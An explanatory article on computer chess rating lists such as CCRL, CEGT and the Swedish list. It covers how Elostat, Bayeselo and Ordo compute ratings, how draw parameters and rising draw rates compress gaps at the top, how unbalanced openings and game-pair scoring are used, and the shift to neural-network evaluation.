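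Only the stronger engines have higher ratings on the Fischer Random list. If CCRL had simply set the level of that list about 300 points higher, the weaker engines should have higher ratings there too. Thirty-five single-processor engines rated above 2500 appear in the same version in both the December list and the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May.

| Rating in the blitz list | Engines | Average difference in Fischer Random |
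|---|---|---|
| 2500 to 2800 | 13 | −38 |
| 2800 to 3100 | 7 | −33 |
| 3200 to 3500 | 10 | +125 |
| above 3500 | 5 | +150 |

Clover 9.1, the strongest of the 35, had 4025 points in Fischer Random and 3734 in blitz. GNU Chess 5.60 had 2768 and 2834. The gap between the two engines was 1257 points in Fischer Random and 900 in blitz. The Fischer Random list has a wider spread, so its best engines are rated above 4000 while its weaker ones are slightly below their blitz ratings.

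Thinking time probably explains little of this. Forty moves in two minutes allows three seconds per move, and two minutes plus one second per move allows an average of four seconds over the same 40 moves. The starting positions are the more likely cause. Strong engines can often draw from the well-studied positions of ordinary chess. If they draw less often from unfamiliar ones, the same difference in strength produces a larger gap in score, and so in rating.

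Time control can also widen the range of ratings on a list, though by less. In December 2023, Obsidian 9.0 was rated 3500 and Clover 6.1 was rated 3477 on CEGT's 40/20 list, compared with about 3534 and 3528 on its much faster 40/4 list. Caissa 1.15 and Altair 6.0.0 were also rated 36 to 39 points higher on the faster list.

A rating of 4090 therefore does not mean that Torch was 300 points stronger than the blitz leaders, or that it would beat a human champion by any particular margin. Pohl (2024) calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines cannot be given human or realistic ratings now that they are superhuman.

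### Reference engines and shifts of level

CEGT and IPON both set the level of their lists by giving Deep Shredder 12, a commercial engine, a rating of exactly 2800, whereas the SSDF used games against people. Fixing one engine's rating is practical because the rating software can restore the level at every update.

Two lists with the same reference engine can still disagree about all the others. In *Houdini 2.0 running for the IPON*, a contributor noted that another list rated Shredder at 2734, and recommended adding 66 points to that list's ratings to compare them with IPON's, where Shredder is at 2800. The other list rated Naum 4.2 at 2785, or 2851 after the correction, while the IPON edition that Bauer posted had it at 2826. The 25-point difference is somewhat more than the error margins explain, and changing the constant to remove it would move Shredder away from 2800.

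CCRL's testing conditions and list headings do not name a reference engine, but the published ratings show how stable the rating level has been. Twenty engines near the top of the Fischer Random list kept the same version between December 2025 and September 2026. They gained three points on average, and none moved by more than nine. An engine's rating can change slightly even when it plays no new games. Torch had 4089 points in *The latest CCRL update (22nd November 2025)* (Banks, 2025) and 4090 a month later, after the same 5,112 games.

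The blitz list has moved less evenly. In CCRL's update thread of August 2025, Yves De Billoëz complained that his engine Belofte lost about five points every few months although he had not changed it. He suspected that strong new engines were taking points from those below. After another contributor showed him how to compare the current list with the one from January 2025, he found mostly losses below 1600, mostly gains around 2700 and small losses above that. This pattern looks like a slow change in the spread of ratings, as on the Swedish list.

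A larger break occurred when CCRL's tester for Chess324 restarted that list from scratch in 2026. Four engines that appear in the same version on both the old and new lists, including Obsidian 16 and Dragon 3.3, lost 17 points on average. The top rating fell from 3853 to 3829, although the new leader, Stockfish 18, was a newer version of an engine already on the old list. A graph of the yearly leaders' ratings would dip, as the Swedish list's does in 2000.

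A much bigger break came in 2012, when the top of CEGT's list fell by about 200 points, a drop that Grace attributed to a change of method. Her figures for the leaders alone cannot show whether CEGT lowered the whole list or compressed its upper end. The rating of an engine far below the leaders could settle this, since it would have fallen by the same 200 points only if CEGT had lowered the whole list.

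### Sizes and leaders in 2026

CCRL's blitz list covered 2,782 programs in May 2026. Its top three, all on eight processors, were Stockfish 17.1 with 3792 points, Torch v4 with 3785 and Obsidian 16.0 with 3778. Reckless 0.9.0, on one processor, shared fifth place with 3766.

The lead in CCRL's Fischer Random list changed hands twice within a year. In February, Stockfish 18 was first with 4103 points after 2,649 games, ahead of Torch. By September, Reckless led Stockfish by 8 points, which is within the margins of error. So are the gaps between the top entries at CEGT. Reckless entered CEGT's 40/20 list in March with 3612 points, the same rating Schüle had given for Stockfish 18 three weeks earlier.

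Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026, and CCRL started testing it immediately. The Stockfish developers put the gain over version 18 at up to 44 points in direct matches, which usually exaggerate progress. Pohl reported on 27 November that the latest development version was 15 points ahead of Stockfish 19 after a 3,000-game match, and 4 points ahead of the version from a week earlier. With that many games the margin of error is at most 12 points either way, so the 15-point lead is probably real, but the 4-point lead could easily be chance.

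The large lists grow much faster than the Swedish one ever did. According to Schüle, CEGT's 40/20 list grew from 1,747,367 games in December 2023 to 2,112,177 in March 2026, or nearly 14,000 a month. The SSDF added about 240 a month in 2023. The large lists still depend on a few people. In the summer of 2025, CEGT stopped its 40/4 list, which had 4,189,730 games, and its list with pondering because it had nobody to administer them. In September 2026, Banks thanked six active CCRL testers, one of whom ran both the Fischer Random and the Chess324 tests.

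## How rating software turns game results into numbers

CCRL calculates its ratings with Bayeselo and CEGT with Ordo. The choice of program and settings affects the ratings. In January 2024, changing one setting moved some engines on CCRL's lists by more than 100 points.

### All the games at once

FIDE updates a human player's rating after each event. The University at Buffalo notes give the rule as new rating = old rating + K × (actual points − expected points). K sets how fast ratings move, and FIDE's values for it include 40 and 10, according to Berg. With K = 10, a player who scores 6 points when 5 were expected gains 10 rating points. The update uses the opponents' ratings at the time, and nobody recalculates it if an opponent later turns out to have been overrated.

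The software behind a machine list looks for the set of ratings that best fits the results of every game in the collection, however old, instead of updating earlier ratings. CCRL, for example, calculated its December 2025 Fischer Random list from all 800,876 games at once.

This suits engines, because an old game is as good a measure of a given version's strength as a new one. It also means that new results can change the rating of a program that has not played for years, as happened to The Baron 3.43 on the Swedish list.

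### Elostat's average opponent

Elostat is the oldest of the three common programs, and CEGT still used it in 2009. It treats an engine's games as if they had all been against one opponent with the average rating of the real ones. It then inverts Elo's formula to find the rating gap that would produce the engine's score. The SSDF's program also averaged opponents this way.

Elostat's shortcut of averaging opponents' ratings fails when the opponents are far apart in strength. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives an example in which A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. Elostat rates them 709, 109, −109 and −709. B scored 25 percent against A and C, whose average rating is 300, so Elostat puts B 191 points below that average. B and C end up 218 points apart, although they drew their only game.

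In one promotion event, the engine NullMover scored 12.5 out of 32 and Natwarlal scored 23.5. Elostat still rated NullMover 320 points higher than Natwarlal, because NullMover's other games were in a stronger division.

Elostat uses a rating gap of 600 points for a perfect score. In Coulom's test, it gave this gap with an error margin of zero after both a 1–0 and a 10–0 result. Its margins depend on how much the results scatter, so they are useless for a handful of games. The Elostat list that Schüle posted in November 2009 has two neighbouring entries with 3003 points after two games each. The engine that drew both games has a margin of 0, while the one that won one and lost one has a margin of ±600.

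### Perfect scores in Bayeselo and Ordo

Rémi Coulom wrote Bayeselo to fix these problems. It finds the set of ratings that makes the actual results most probable. It also assumes at the start that the ratings lie close together. This assumption, called a prior, consists of a few virtual draws added to the real games, so an engine needs many games to build a large lead. Bayeselo puts the winner 82 points ahead after 1–0 and 338 points ahead after 10–0. In the four-player example it rates B and C only 16 points apart, with C higher because C had the black pieces in their draw.

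Miguel Ballicora's Ordo has no prior. Posting as michiguel in *Ordo release (rating software, ELO-like)*, he explained that it adjusts the ratings until every player's expected points equal its actual points. He had derived the formula from an analogy with physics, in which particles are more likely to settle in a lower energy level, without studying how the other programs worked. Coulom pointed out in the same discussion that, for games without draws, Ballicora's condition is equivalent to choosing the most probable ratings.

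No finite rating satisfies the condition for an engine that has won all its games. One user merged the CCRL and CEGT games with those of another tournament series, WBEC, and ran Ordo on more than a million results. King Of Kings 1.95, which had won all 28 of its games, received the same rating as Houdini on four processors, the strongest engine in the file. Ballicora then ran Ordo on the WBEC games alone and removed four engines with perfect or zero scores. This left other engines with such scores, and he had to remove seven in all before the ratings settled. He later added a tool that does this automatically.

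Ordo can go wrong in other ways when it has few games. A user called Ferdy made up a pool of nine games and had Ordo estimate White's advantage from them. White had scored 7.5 points out of 9, so Ordo attributed most of the results to colour. It ranked a player with half a point from five games above one with 2.5 points from three. Engines on the large lists play hundreds or thousands of games each, so Ordo's lack of a prior hardly matters there.

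Ordo estimates error margins by simulating the results of all the games many times, using the probabilities that its ratings imply, and measuring how much the resulting ratings vary. CEGT's command, which Schüle posted in 2024, specifies 400 simulations.

The same command sets CEGT's anchor, Deep Shredder 12. Without an anchor, the program sets the average of the list to 2300 (Ballicora 2015, *Ordo*). In the 2009 Elostat list, the same 64-bit, one-processor version of Deep Shredder 12 had 2989 points. Fixing it at 2800 lowered it by 189 points, which probably explains most of the 200-point drop at the top of CEGT's list in 2012. If so, CEGT moved its whole list down rather than compressing the ratings at the top.

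### How much a draw counts

Elostat and Ordo use only the score. Bayeselo has a draw model, which gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Shawul, in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, posted the relevant lines of its code. Let f(x) be Elo's formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)), let d be the rating gap, and let D be a number called the draw parameter. Leaving out White's advantage, which Bayeselo sets at about 33 points,

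probability of a win = f(d − D)

probability of a loss = f(−d − D)

and the remaining probability goes to draws. A larger D makes draws more likely. Two equal engines draw 27 percent of their games if D is 97.3, Bayeselo's default, and 80 percent if D is 382.

These formulas have a consequence that is not obvious. A little algebra shows that

probability of a draw = (10^(D/200) − 1) × probability of a win × probability of a loss.

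The first factor does not depend on d, so when D is fixed, a draw has the same effect on the estimated gap as one win plus one loss. In Ordo, two draws have that effect.

A program that wins 20 games, draws 80 and loses none scores 60 percent, and the plain formula gives a rating gap of 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or 70 points. Bayeselo counts each draw as one win and one loss, so the match becomes 100 wins and 80 losses. If d is the rating gap, D is Bayeselo's draw parameter, a = 10^(d/400) and t = 10^(D/400), the most probable gap satisfies 4a² − ta − 5 = 0. With D = 97.3, t is 1.751 and a is 1.358, which gives d = 53. With D = 382, t is 9.016 and a is 2.714, which gives d = 173.

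The second figure and the plain 70 are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Bayeselo therefore finishes by multiplying all ratings by 4t / (1 + t)², so that a small gap between two engines predicts the same score as it would in Elo's formula.

| D | Draws between equal engines | Gap before scaling | Scaling factor | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.3 | 27% | 53 | 0.926 | 49 |
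| 194 | 51% | 78 | 0.743 | 58 |
| 382 | 80% | 173 | 0.360 | 62 |

With the default D, Bayeselo's best fit for this match has about 44 wins and 30 losses, although the real match had no losses. The fit's expected score is 57 percent instead of 60, so the estimated rating gap is smaller too. With D = 382, the fit is much better, at about 23 wins, 73 draws and 4 losses. Most of the remaining difference from 70 points comes from the scaling, which is exact only for small gaps.

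More games do not remove the effect. Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, asked about an engine that scored 76 percent against another over a million games, a lead of 200 points by Elo's formula. Ferdy ran Bayeselo on results with 52 percent wins and 48 percent draws, and got a lead of 158 points after 1,000 games and 160 after 10,000. Kaufman assumed that the lead would be 200 if there were no draws. By the formulas above it would be about 240, because the default setting includes an allowance for draws, which raises the estimated difference when there are none. The same score can produce a gap of 160 points near the top of a list and more than 200 near the bottom, where weak engines seldom draw.

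### CCRL's change of setting

CCRL had struggled with these settings earlier, in July 2012, when it recalculated its lists with D estimated from its own games and the scaling step switched off. In *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012), the programmer Uri Blass pointed out that, of two matches on the Fischer Random list, the one with the higher winning score was worth fewer points. Chiron had scored 64.5 percent against Deep Sjeng, with 29 draws, which Bayeselo counted as 103 points. Critter had scored 65.5 percent against Stockfish, with 43 draws, which counted as only 96. Adam Hair of CCRL explained that the higher draw rate had lowered the second figure.

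Hair had favoured switching the scaling off because he thought it compressed the ratings. A contributor named Michel persuaded him otherwise in a heated forum argument that September. The unscaled ratings fit Bayeselo's own formulas, while the scaled ones approximate ordinary Elo ratings. Michel calculated that, for D = 200, a scaled gap of 200 points predicts a score of 77 percent, close to the 76 percent in ordinary Elo. According to *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, CCRL then returned to the default scaling, and by 2023 it was using the default D as well.

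In April 2023 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who had worked on the engines Komodo and Dragon, asked CCRL to update the draw parameter. Coulom had estimated the default from 29,610 WBEC games in about 2005, when engines were much weaker and drew less often. Kaufman suspected that the old value was compressing the ratings at the top of the list and hiding progress that CEGT's list showed. He suggested a value of 150 to 160. The testers said they would gladly use better values but did not know how to calculate them.

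Szots reported in *CCRL question re bayeselo* that setting the draw parameter to 150 widened the 40/15 list by 6 percent, from 2,156 points to 2,293, less than Kaufman had expected. Dragon's gain from version 2.5 to 3.2 grew from 20 points to 21, so the draw parameter could hardly explain why its progress looked small. The trial also produced error margins of more than 100 points for weak engines with hundreds of games. The blitz list already had this problem with the default settings. One engine on it had a margin of almost 800 points either way after 381 games.

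A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times reopened the question in January 2024. He had traced the strange margins to Bayeselo's method of calculating them, and another of its methods gave sensible ones. He had also found that Hair had calculated a D of 154 for the 40/15 list about ten years earlier. He then ran all the 40/15 games through Ordo, which estimated that equal opponents draw 49.6 percent of the time (Modern Times 2024, *CCRL question re bayeselo*). Szots used the command "mm 1 1" to have Bayeselo estimate D from the same games and got 194, which implies a draw rate of 51 percent, close to Ordo's estimate.

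CCRL recalculated all its lists with "mm 1 1" that month. Marcel Vanthoor, who writes the engine Rustic, noticed the effect before he knew the cause. In Vanthoor (2024), *CCRL rating list*, he wrote that he now had to expect a rating of about 2050 for his current version instead of 2170. Other engines below 2400 had also lost more than 100 points, those near 3000 had barely moved, and Stockfish had gained about 50, as far as he remembered. Kaufman estimated that the ratings' distance from 3000 had grown by somewhat over 10 percent. Like the Swedish cut of 2000, the recalculation caused an abrupt shift in the yearly leaders' ratings that did not reflect a change in engine strength.

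The Chess324 list instead became slightly narrower. Kaufman thought the new estimate of White's advantage mattered more there because the draw rate was fairly normal.

The new setting still uses one value of D for engines of every strength. Michel objected that draws depend on the engines' strength as well as the gap between them. Kaufman thought that D = 192 would suit engines above about 2700 and D = 154 would suit a range starting at about 2200. Any single value leaves the list too narrow at the top and too wide at the bottom. In a match that is nearly all draws, the formulas give a rating gap about 64 percent as large as plain Elo's with the old default, and 75 percent as large with D = 194.

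One remedy is to let the draw parameter vary with strength. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), which covers human players, uses the same two curves for wins and losses as Bayeselo, but its parameters for White's advantage and for draws depend on both players' ratings. FIDE fitted these parameters to 7,674,837 games.

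## Rising draw rates and shrinking gaps at the top

Elo's formula converts a score into a rating gap, and every draw pulls the score towards 50 percent. An engine that never loses but draws 90 percent of its games scores 55 percent, which is a lead of only 35 points. An engine that draws a share d of its games against a set of opponents scores at most 1 − d/2, so its lead over them cannot exceed 400 × log10((2 − d) / d).

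| Share of draws | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 70% | 108 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 3 |

On CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, Reckless 0.9.0 drew 89.9 percent of its 1,590 games and scored 54.8 percent, which works out to about 157 wins and 4 losses. The Elo formula converts that score into a lead of 33 points over its average opponent.

The Stockfish FAQ illustrates how draws shrink rating gaps with a match of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. It describes the result as a convincing win, but the rating difference is only 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a difference of about 390 points.

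### How often engines draw

Across the whole CCRL blitz list, 45.9 percent of games were draws. The leaders draw much more often, since that average includes weak engines and mismatches. The table below averages CCRL's draw rates for individual engines over groups of ten neighbouring entries.

| Ratings of the ten entries | Average draw rate |
|---|---|
| 3752 to 3792 (the top ten) | 82% |
| 3482 to 3520 | 61% |
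| 3293 to 3322 | 50% |
| 2992 to 3032 | 37% |
| 2480 to 2513 | 24% |

The leader, Stockfish 17.1, drew 74.8 percent of its games, a smaller share than most of its nearest rivals. It won about a quarter and lost one in 250.

More thinking time also produces more draws. Older CCRL figures on the Chessprogramming wiki show 31.0 percent draws at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 37.2 percent at 40 moves in 40 minutes. The Stockfish wiki's *Useful data* page has a cleaner comparison. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from the same balanced openings at two speeds, with the engines playing each opening twice and swapping colours. The share of these pairs that ended level rose from 45 percent at 10 seconds per side to 62 percent at one minute, and the measured gap between the engines fell from 108 points to 72.

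The evidence that draw rates have risen over the years is less direct, because the mix of engines in a list changes. Bayeselo's original setting, from about 2005, implied that equal engines draw 27 percent of their games. The setting CCRL adopted in 2024 implies 51 percent.

Draw rates in the TCEC finals, by contrast, fell overall. My TCEC Experience's *Season 9, superfinal stats* (2016) gives 89 percent for season 8 and 75 percent for season 9. The same blog reported 79 percent in *Season 15 superfinal statistics* (2019), 64 percent in *Season 24 superfinal statistics* (2023) and 47 percent in *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Although the finalists had become much stronger, draws fell because the organisers chose openings that gave one side a larger advantage.

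### Eight entries within 18 points

The last Swedish list, of December 2023, did not use such openings. Its top eight entries, all versions of Lc0, Stockfish or Dragon, are rated between 3586 and 3568. An 18-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of 21 out of 40, and the printed error margins for these entries range from 25 to 50 rating points. Sandin called the top "extremely congested". In 40-game matches, Stockfish 16 drew 20–20 with both Lc0 0.29.0 and Dragon 3.3 and beat Dragon 2.51 by 21–19. Dragon 3.3 lost to Lc0 by 19.5–20.5.

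Programmers were still making progress. *Useful data* reports a tournament of five-second games in which Stockfish 15 was 109 to 151 points above Stockfish 13, depending on the openings, and at least 468 points above Stockfish 8. On the Swedish list, Stockfish 15 was four points above Stockfish 13, and the newer Stockfish 16 beat Stockfish 8 by 28–12, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. The margin of error over forty games is roughly 60 points either way, far too small to explain the difference between 147 and 468.

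The SSDF's slow games and eight-core computers made draws more likely, as did the programs' own opening books, which usually led to equal positions.

### Why strong engines draw

Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so one explanation for rising draw rates is that engines are approaching perfection. Testers can check one consequence of this by having two engines play a pair of games from the same position, swapping colours. Perfect players would draw both games if the position is a draw and win one each if it is a win for White, so neither could ever win the pair.

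In *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, Pohl (2026) has Stockfish 19 play other engines in pairs of long games from openings that favour White. Stockfish 18 scored 45.8 percent against it in 3,000 games, so Stockfish 19 finished about 250 points ahead. Black won only 41 of the 39,000 games in the whole test, so a won pair was nearly always one win and one draw, a margin of one point. Stockfish 19 must therefore have won about 250 more pairs than it lost, and at least a sixth of the 1,500 pairs had a winner. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was still making mistakes in half-hour games that Stockfish 19 avoided.

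Engines seem close to perfect in simple endgames. Access to six-piece tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces, added 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only 3 to Stockfish 15. For Stockfish 17.1, a newer copy of *Useful data* reports a gain of 1.3 points with a margin of error of 1.5, so there may be no gain. These tests used very short time controls, and the gain would probably be even smaller with more thinking time. But most games are decided long before six pieces remain.

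The second explanation is that balanced openings hide differences in strength. From an equal position, a player can usually make several small mistakes before the position is lost. An engine that makes half as many small mistakes as its opponent is clearly better, but the two may still draw if neither makes enough to lose. The Swedish results fit this explanation well. If this explanation is right, the rating gap between the same two engines should widen when games start from positions where one side is closer to losing. In the tests described below, the gap widens by a factor of two or three.

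A third possibility is that engines have grown more alike. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, a strong network from the Leela project, which makes Lc0, rescores all the positions used to train Stockfish. Engines that learn from the same evaluations may overlook the same things, and so fail to exploit each other's mistakes.

On CCRL's blitz list, ten engines are rated between 3699 and 3706. Two of them, Lc0 0.29.0 and Stoofvlees II, use large neural networks on a graphics card, and the other eight run on ordinary processors. The eight drew 84 percent of their games on average, while Lc0 drew 80 percent and Stoofvlees 75 percent. Differing from the other engines seems to lower the draw rate a little, although two engines are a small sample.

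Another comparison shows no effect of engine similarity on draw rates. In 2020 SCCT, a private series of engine tournaments, held an event mainly for close relatives of Stockfish. The top ten engines finished within 40 points of each other, and 69 percent of the games were draws. That year's TCEC final, between Stockfish and the very different Lc0, had a draw rate of 71 percent, according to My TCEC Experience's *season 17 superfinal statistics* (2020). The similar rates may be a coincidence, because the openings and time controls differed and the SCCT engines used a setting that discourages draws.

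Four programs by different authors played in the 2023 world championships in Valencia. *The future of computer chess tournaments* reports that one of them, Jonny, ran on 100 machines with 32 cores each in the open event, while Arasan ran on a single 32-core machine. Jonny still drew all its games, using an opening book that contained only main lines. In the speed championship, all four programs were tied after 12 rounds, and technical problems or operators' errors had decided most of the games that were not drawn. The organisers then added 12 games from preselected positions, without opening books, and four of them were decisive. These unrelated engines drew almost all their games until the openings changed, which points to the openings as the main cause of the draws, with similarity between engines adding a little.

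A direct test would be to play many game pairs between related engines, and between unrelated engines of the same strength, with the same openings and thinking time. If related engines overlook the same things, they should draw more often than the unrelated ones.

### Is there a highest possible rating?

If today's leaders could draw 95 percent of their games against any opponent, no future engine could outperform them by more than about 17 Elo points in a match. A contributor to a Lichess forum believes that engines have nearly reached this point. He thinks current Stockfish, with three minutes per move on eight cores, would draw most games from the starting position even against an engine from 10 or 20 years in the future.

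Earlier estimates came from doubling an engine's thinking time. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the engine Komodo 9.3 play copies of itself with twice as much time, in matches of 3,000 games. The first doubling, from 10 to 20 seconds per side, gained 144 points, and the eighth, from 21 to 43 minutes, gained 51. In TalkChess' *Doubling of time control*, the contributor Ajedrecista fitted a curve that levels off 863 points above the 10-second games, or 97 above the longest ones. That limit depends mostly on the type of curve he chose. An earlier curve he tried, which had no limit, overshot the last result by 195 points. The limit would also apply only to Komodo 9.3 given more time, and a better program could exceed it.

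In the same thread, Kai Laskos had guessed that at 3700 to 3800 points on CCRL's scale a doubling would gain nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 was rated about 3700 on eight processors and had lost 13 of its 1,390 blitz games. Laskos then withdrew his estimate. He wrote that the limit depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and the draw model, and that even perfect play has no fixed rating.

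His example was a tablebase for all 32 pieces, which would never lose but would treat all drawing moves as equally good and set its opponents no problems. If it won half its games against some weaker engines and drew the rest, it would score 75 percent and be rated 191 points above them. A fallible engine that set traps might win 80 percent of its games against the same opponents and draw the rest, which would put it 382 points above them and give it a higher rating than the perfect player.

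The top rating on CCRL's blitz list was 3792 in May 2026, within the range Laskos had guessed. It had risen by about 90 points in five and a half years, and perhaps 50 of those came from the change of Bayeselo settings in 2024. On Pohl's list, which uses unbalanced openings, Stockfish gained 94 points in the three years from version 16 to version 19. Balanced openings, rather than a limit on engine strength, therefore explain the near standstill on the blitz list.

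### Openings that favour one side

Testers usually reduce draws by starting games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage, and each engine plays White once from each position. The best positions are near the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly stronger engine can win with White and draw with Black.

Pohl's Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO) are the best-known collection. *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes how Pohl made the latest edition. He took games between people rated at least 2200, cut them off after six or eight moves, and removed duplicates and positions missing a queen. The engine KomodoDragon 3.3 then evaluated each remaining position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days. Pohl sorted the positions by White's advantage, starting with a band of 0.85 to 0.94 pawns. That band holds 6,696 of the 185,983 six-move openings, or 3.6 percent.

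The narrow selection bears on an old dispute about whether these positions are real chess. In the TalkChess thread *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), one contributor objected that top human games seldom start from them, and the CCRL tester Modern Times replied that they come from human games. Both are right, because people did play the moves but Pohl kept only the few openings that went badly for Black.

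The choice of openings greatly affects the result. In *Anti Draw Openings*, Pohl had Stockfish 15 play KomodoDragon 3.1 at three minutes per side plus one second per move, with 1,000 games for most opening sets.

| Openings | Draws | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Balsa (balanced) | 94.2% | 16 |
| Average of four balanced sets | 88.7% | 30 |
| Chess324 | 78.4% | 56 |
| UHO, six moves, advantage 0.90 to 0.99 | 56.0% | 100 |
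| White starts a pawn up, advantage 1.00 to 1.09, six moves | 44.8% | 110 |
| Black may not castle, four moves | 37.3% | 72 |

The margin of error is about 7 points for the four balanced sets and 14 for the UHO set, so chance cannot explain the difference between 30 and 100 points. Shuffling the pieces, as in Chess324, also widens the gap, which fits the wider spread of ratings in CCRL's lists for shuffled chess.

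Pohl measured gaps between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 of 15 and 24 rating points with two balanced opening sets, and 67 to 92 with unbalanced ones. In Banks's tournament *The Elite 2023-2*, the two engines shared first place, each scoring 40.5 out of 70. Banks had chosen an opening book meant to produce about 70 percent draws.

Too much bias is also harmful, because White then wins both games of the pair. Pohl recommends openings that produce draw rates of 45 to 60 percent and warns that rating gaps shrink at lower rates. His own larger tests hardly show this. As the draw rate fell from 55 to 35 percent, Stockfish 16's lead over Torch 1 fell from 80 points to 75, a change well within the margin of error.

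TCEC's organisers adopted the same approach for their finals. For the season 20 final, Jeroen Noomen arranged the openings in order of rising bias, according to Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish and Lc0 had five wins each after 70 games, and Stockfish then won the last 30 by nine wins to three. Twelve decisive games is a small sample, and equal engines would produce a result at least that good for Stockfish about one time in 14, but the pattern agrees with Pohl's tests. By 2025 the organisers were taking some openings from Pohl's collection, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025).

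### Scoring pairs of games

A pair of games can give an engine 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes with Fishtest, which runs games on volunteers' computers and counts these five outcomes instead of wins, draws and losses. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says this saves a lot of computing.

Pairing reduces the number of games needed because the openings are biased. If White wins most decisive games, each engine's wins and losses largely cancel within a pair, so results vary much less between pairs than they would between separate games. In a match posted in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni, 2025), a development version of Stockfish led Stockfish 17 by 42 rating points, with 1,605 wins, 1,012 losses and 2,285 draws. Treating the 4,902 games as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.36 points per game and a margin of error of 7 rating points either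 way. Calculating from the pairs reduces these to 0.20 and 4. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about three times as many games for the same precision.

The development version won 773 of the 2,451 pairs, lost 183 and split the rest. Testers have at least four ways to turn this match into a number:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, by game | Elo's formula for a score of 56.0% | 42 |
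| Elo, by pair | Elo's formula with each pair counted as one win, draw or loss (62.0%) | 85 |
| Normalized Elo | 347.4 × (score − 0.5) / standard deviation per game | 103 |
| Normalized game-pair Elo | 100 × log10(pairs won / pairs lost), counting 2–0 pairs twice | 63 |

The gap between a lead measured by game and one measured by game pair grows with the difference in strength. The website Next Chess Move tested a development version against Stockfish 15 in 488 games and found a lead of 114 points by game and 254 by pair.

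Normalized Elo measures how easily a test can detect a difference. It alone determines how many games a test needs, so it is useful for planning. It is a poor measure of strength because it changes a great deal with the openings, as the match between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 at one minute per side shows.

| Measure | Unbalanced openings | Balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 164 | 72 |
| Normalized Elo | 494 | 178 |
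| Normalized game-pair Elo | 221 | 205 |

The normalized Elo figures can be calculated from the pair counts in *Useful data*, which gives the other two figures directly. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of normalized Elo, so the balanced openings would require almost eight times as many games to detect the same difference.

Normalized game-pair Elo is nearly the same for both sets of openings, so the Stockfish developers recommend it for comparing engines. The results differed more at 10 seconds per side, at 185 and 155 points. The measure also depends on how many pairs the weaker engine wins, which can be very few. Stockfish 14 won 131 of 35,840 pairs from the balanced openings, and would probably have won none in a match of 100 pairs.

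Two programs can also be compared without rating formulas, by measuring how much more thinking time the weaker one needs to play equally well. At 10 seconds per side, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 with both sets of openings. At one minute per side, it needed about 16 times as much. Extra time adds less strength in longer games, so the larger factor does not mean that Stockfish 17 had a bigger lead at one minute.

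### Old and new numbers

These methods make it easier to rank engines but harder to compare the results with older results. Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 17, for example, varies by source. SCCT (2026), which used strong openings, found a lead of 3 points, with 73 percent of games drawn. Pohl's list shows a lead of 29 points. The Stockfish developers report a lead of up to 46 points, with four game pairs won for each one lost.

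The measured gain from faster hardware also depends on the openings and the scoring rule. Strangmüller had Stockfish 13 on 32 threads play itself on 16. The 32-thread side led by 20 points with ordinary openings, 39 with Pohl's balanced "Drawkiller" positions, in which the kings start in opposite corners, and 64 with the unbalanced version. When Pohl rescored the last match with a variant of the Armageddon rule, under which a draw counts as a win for Black, the lead rose to 131.

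If some of a list's testers use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, a top engine's rating also depends on how many of its games came from each group. Kaufman described this problem on TalkChess in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021).

No single factor can convert rating gaps measured with balanced openings into gaps measured with unbalanced ones. In five-second games, the gap between Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 11 was 231 points with unbalanced openings and 242 with one of the balanced sets. Between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, the unbalanced gap was 1.5 times the balanced one at 10 seconds per side and 2.3 times at one minute. For Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon 3.1, at three minutes, it was more than three times as large. The choice of openings matters most for strong engines with plenty of time, so if a list switched to unbalanced openings, its gaps would widen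 at the top and stay much the same at the bottom.

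## Neural network evaluation in the chess record

Between 2017 and 2020, neural networks replaced the handwritten code that chess engines had used to evaluate positions since the first Swedish list. By then the strongest engines drew most of their games with each other, and the lists show different gains from the change. For one pair of Stockfish versions, the measured gain ranges from 18 to 130 points.

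### Hand-written evaluation and AlphaZero

A conventional engine has a search, which plays out lines of moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores the position at the end of each line. Stockfish's search method, alpha-beta, abandons a line once it can no longer affect the choice of move. Up to version 11, Stockfish's evaluation was a formula that combined human-chosen concepts such as material, pawn structure and attacks on the king, and the developers adjusted the weights by playing test games. Such a formula takes little time to calculate, so the engine can examine a huge number of positions.

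DeepMind's program AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and spends much more computing on each. It evaluates them with a large neural network that learned by playing against itself and runs on graphics cards or similar chips. For each position, the network estimates the result and gives a probability for every legal move. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search starts with the more probable moves and returns most often to those that keep producing good estimates. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

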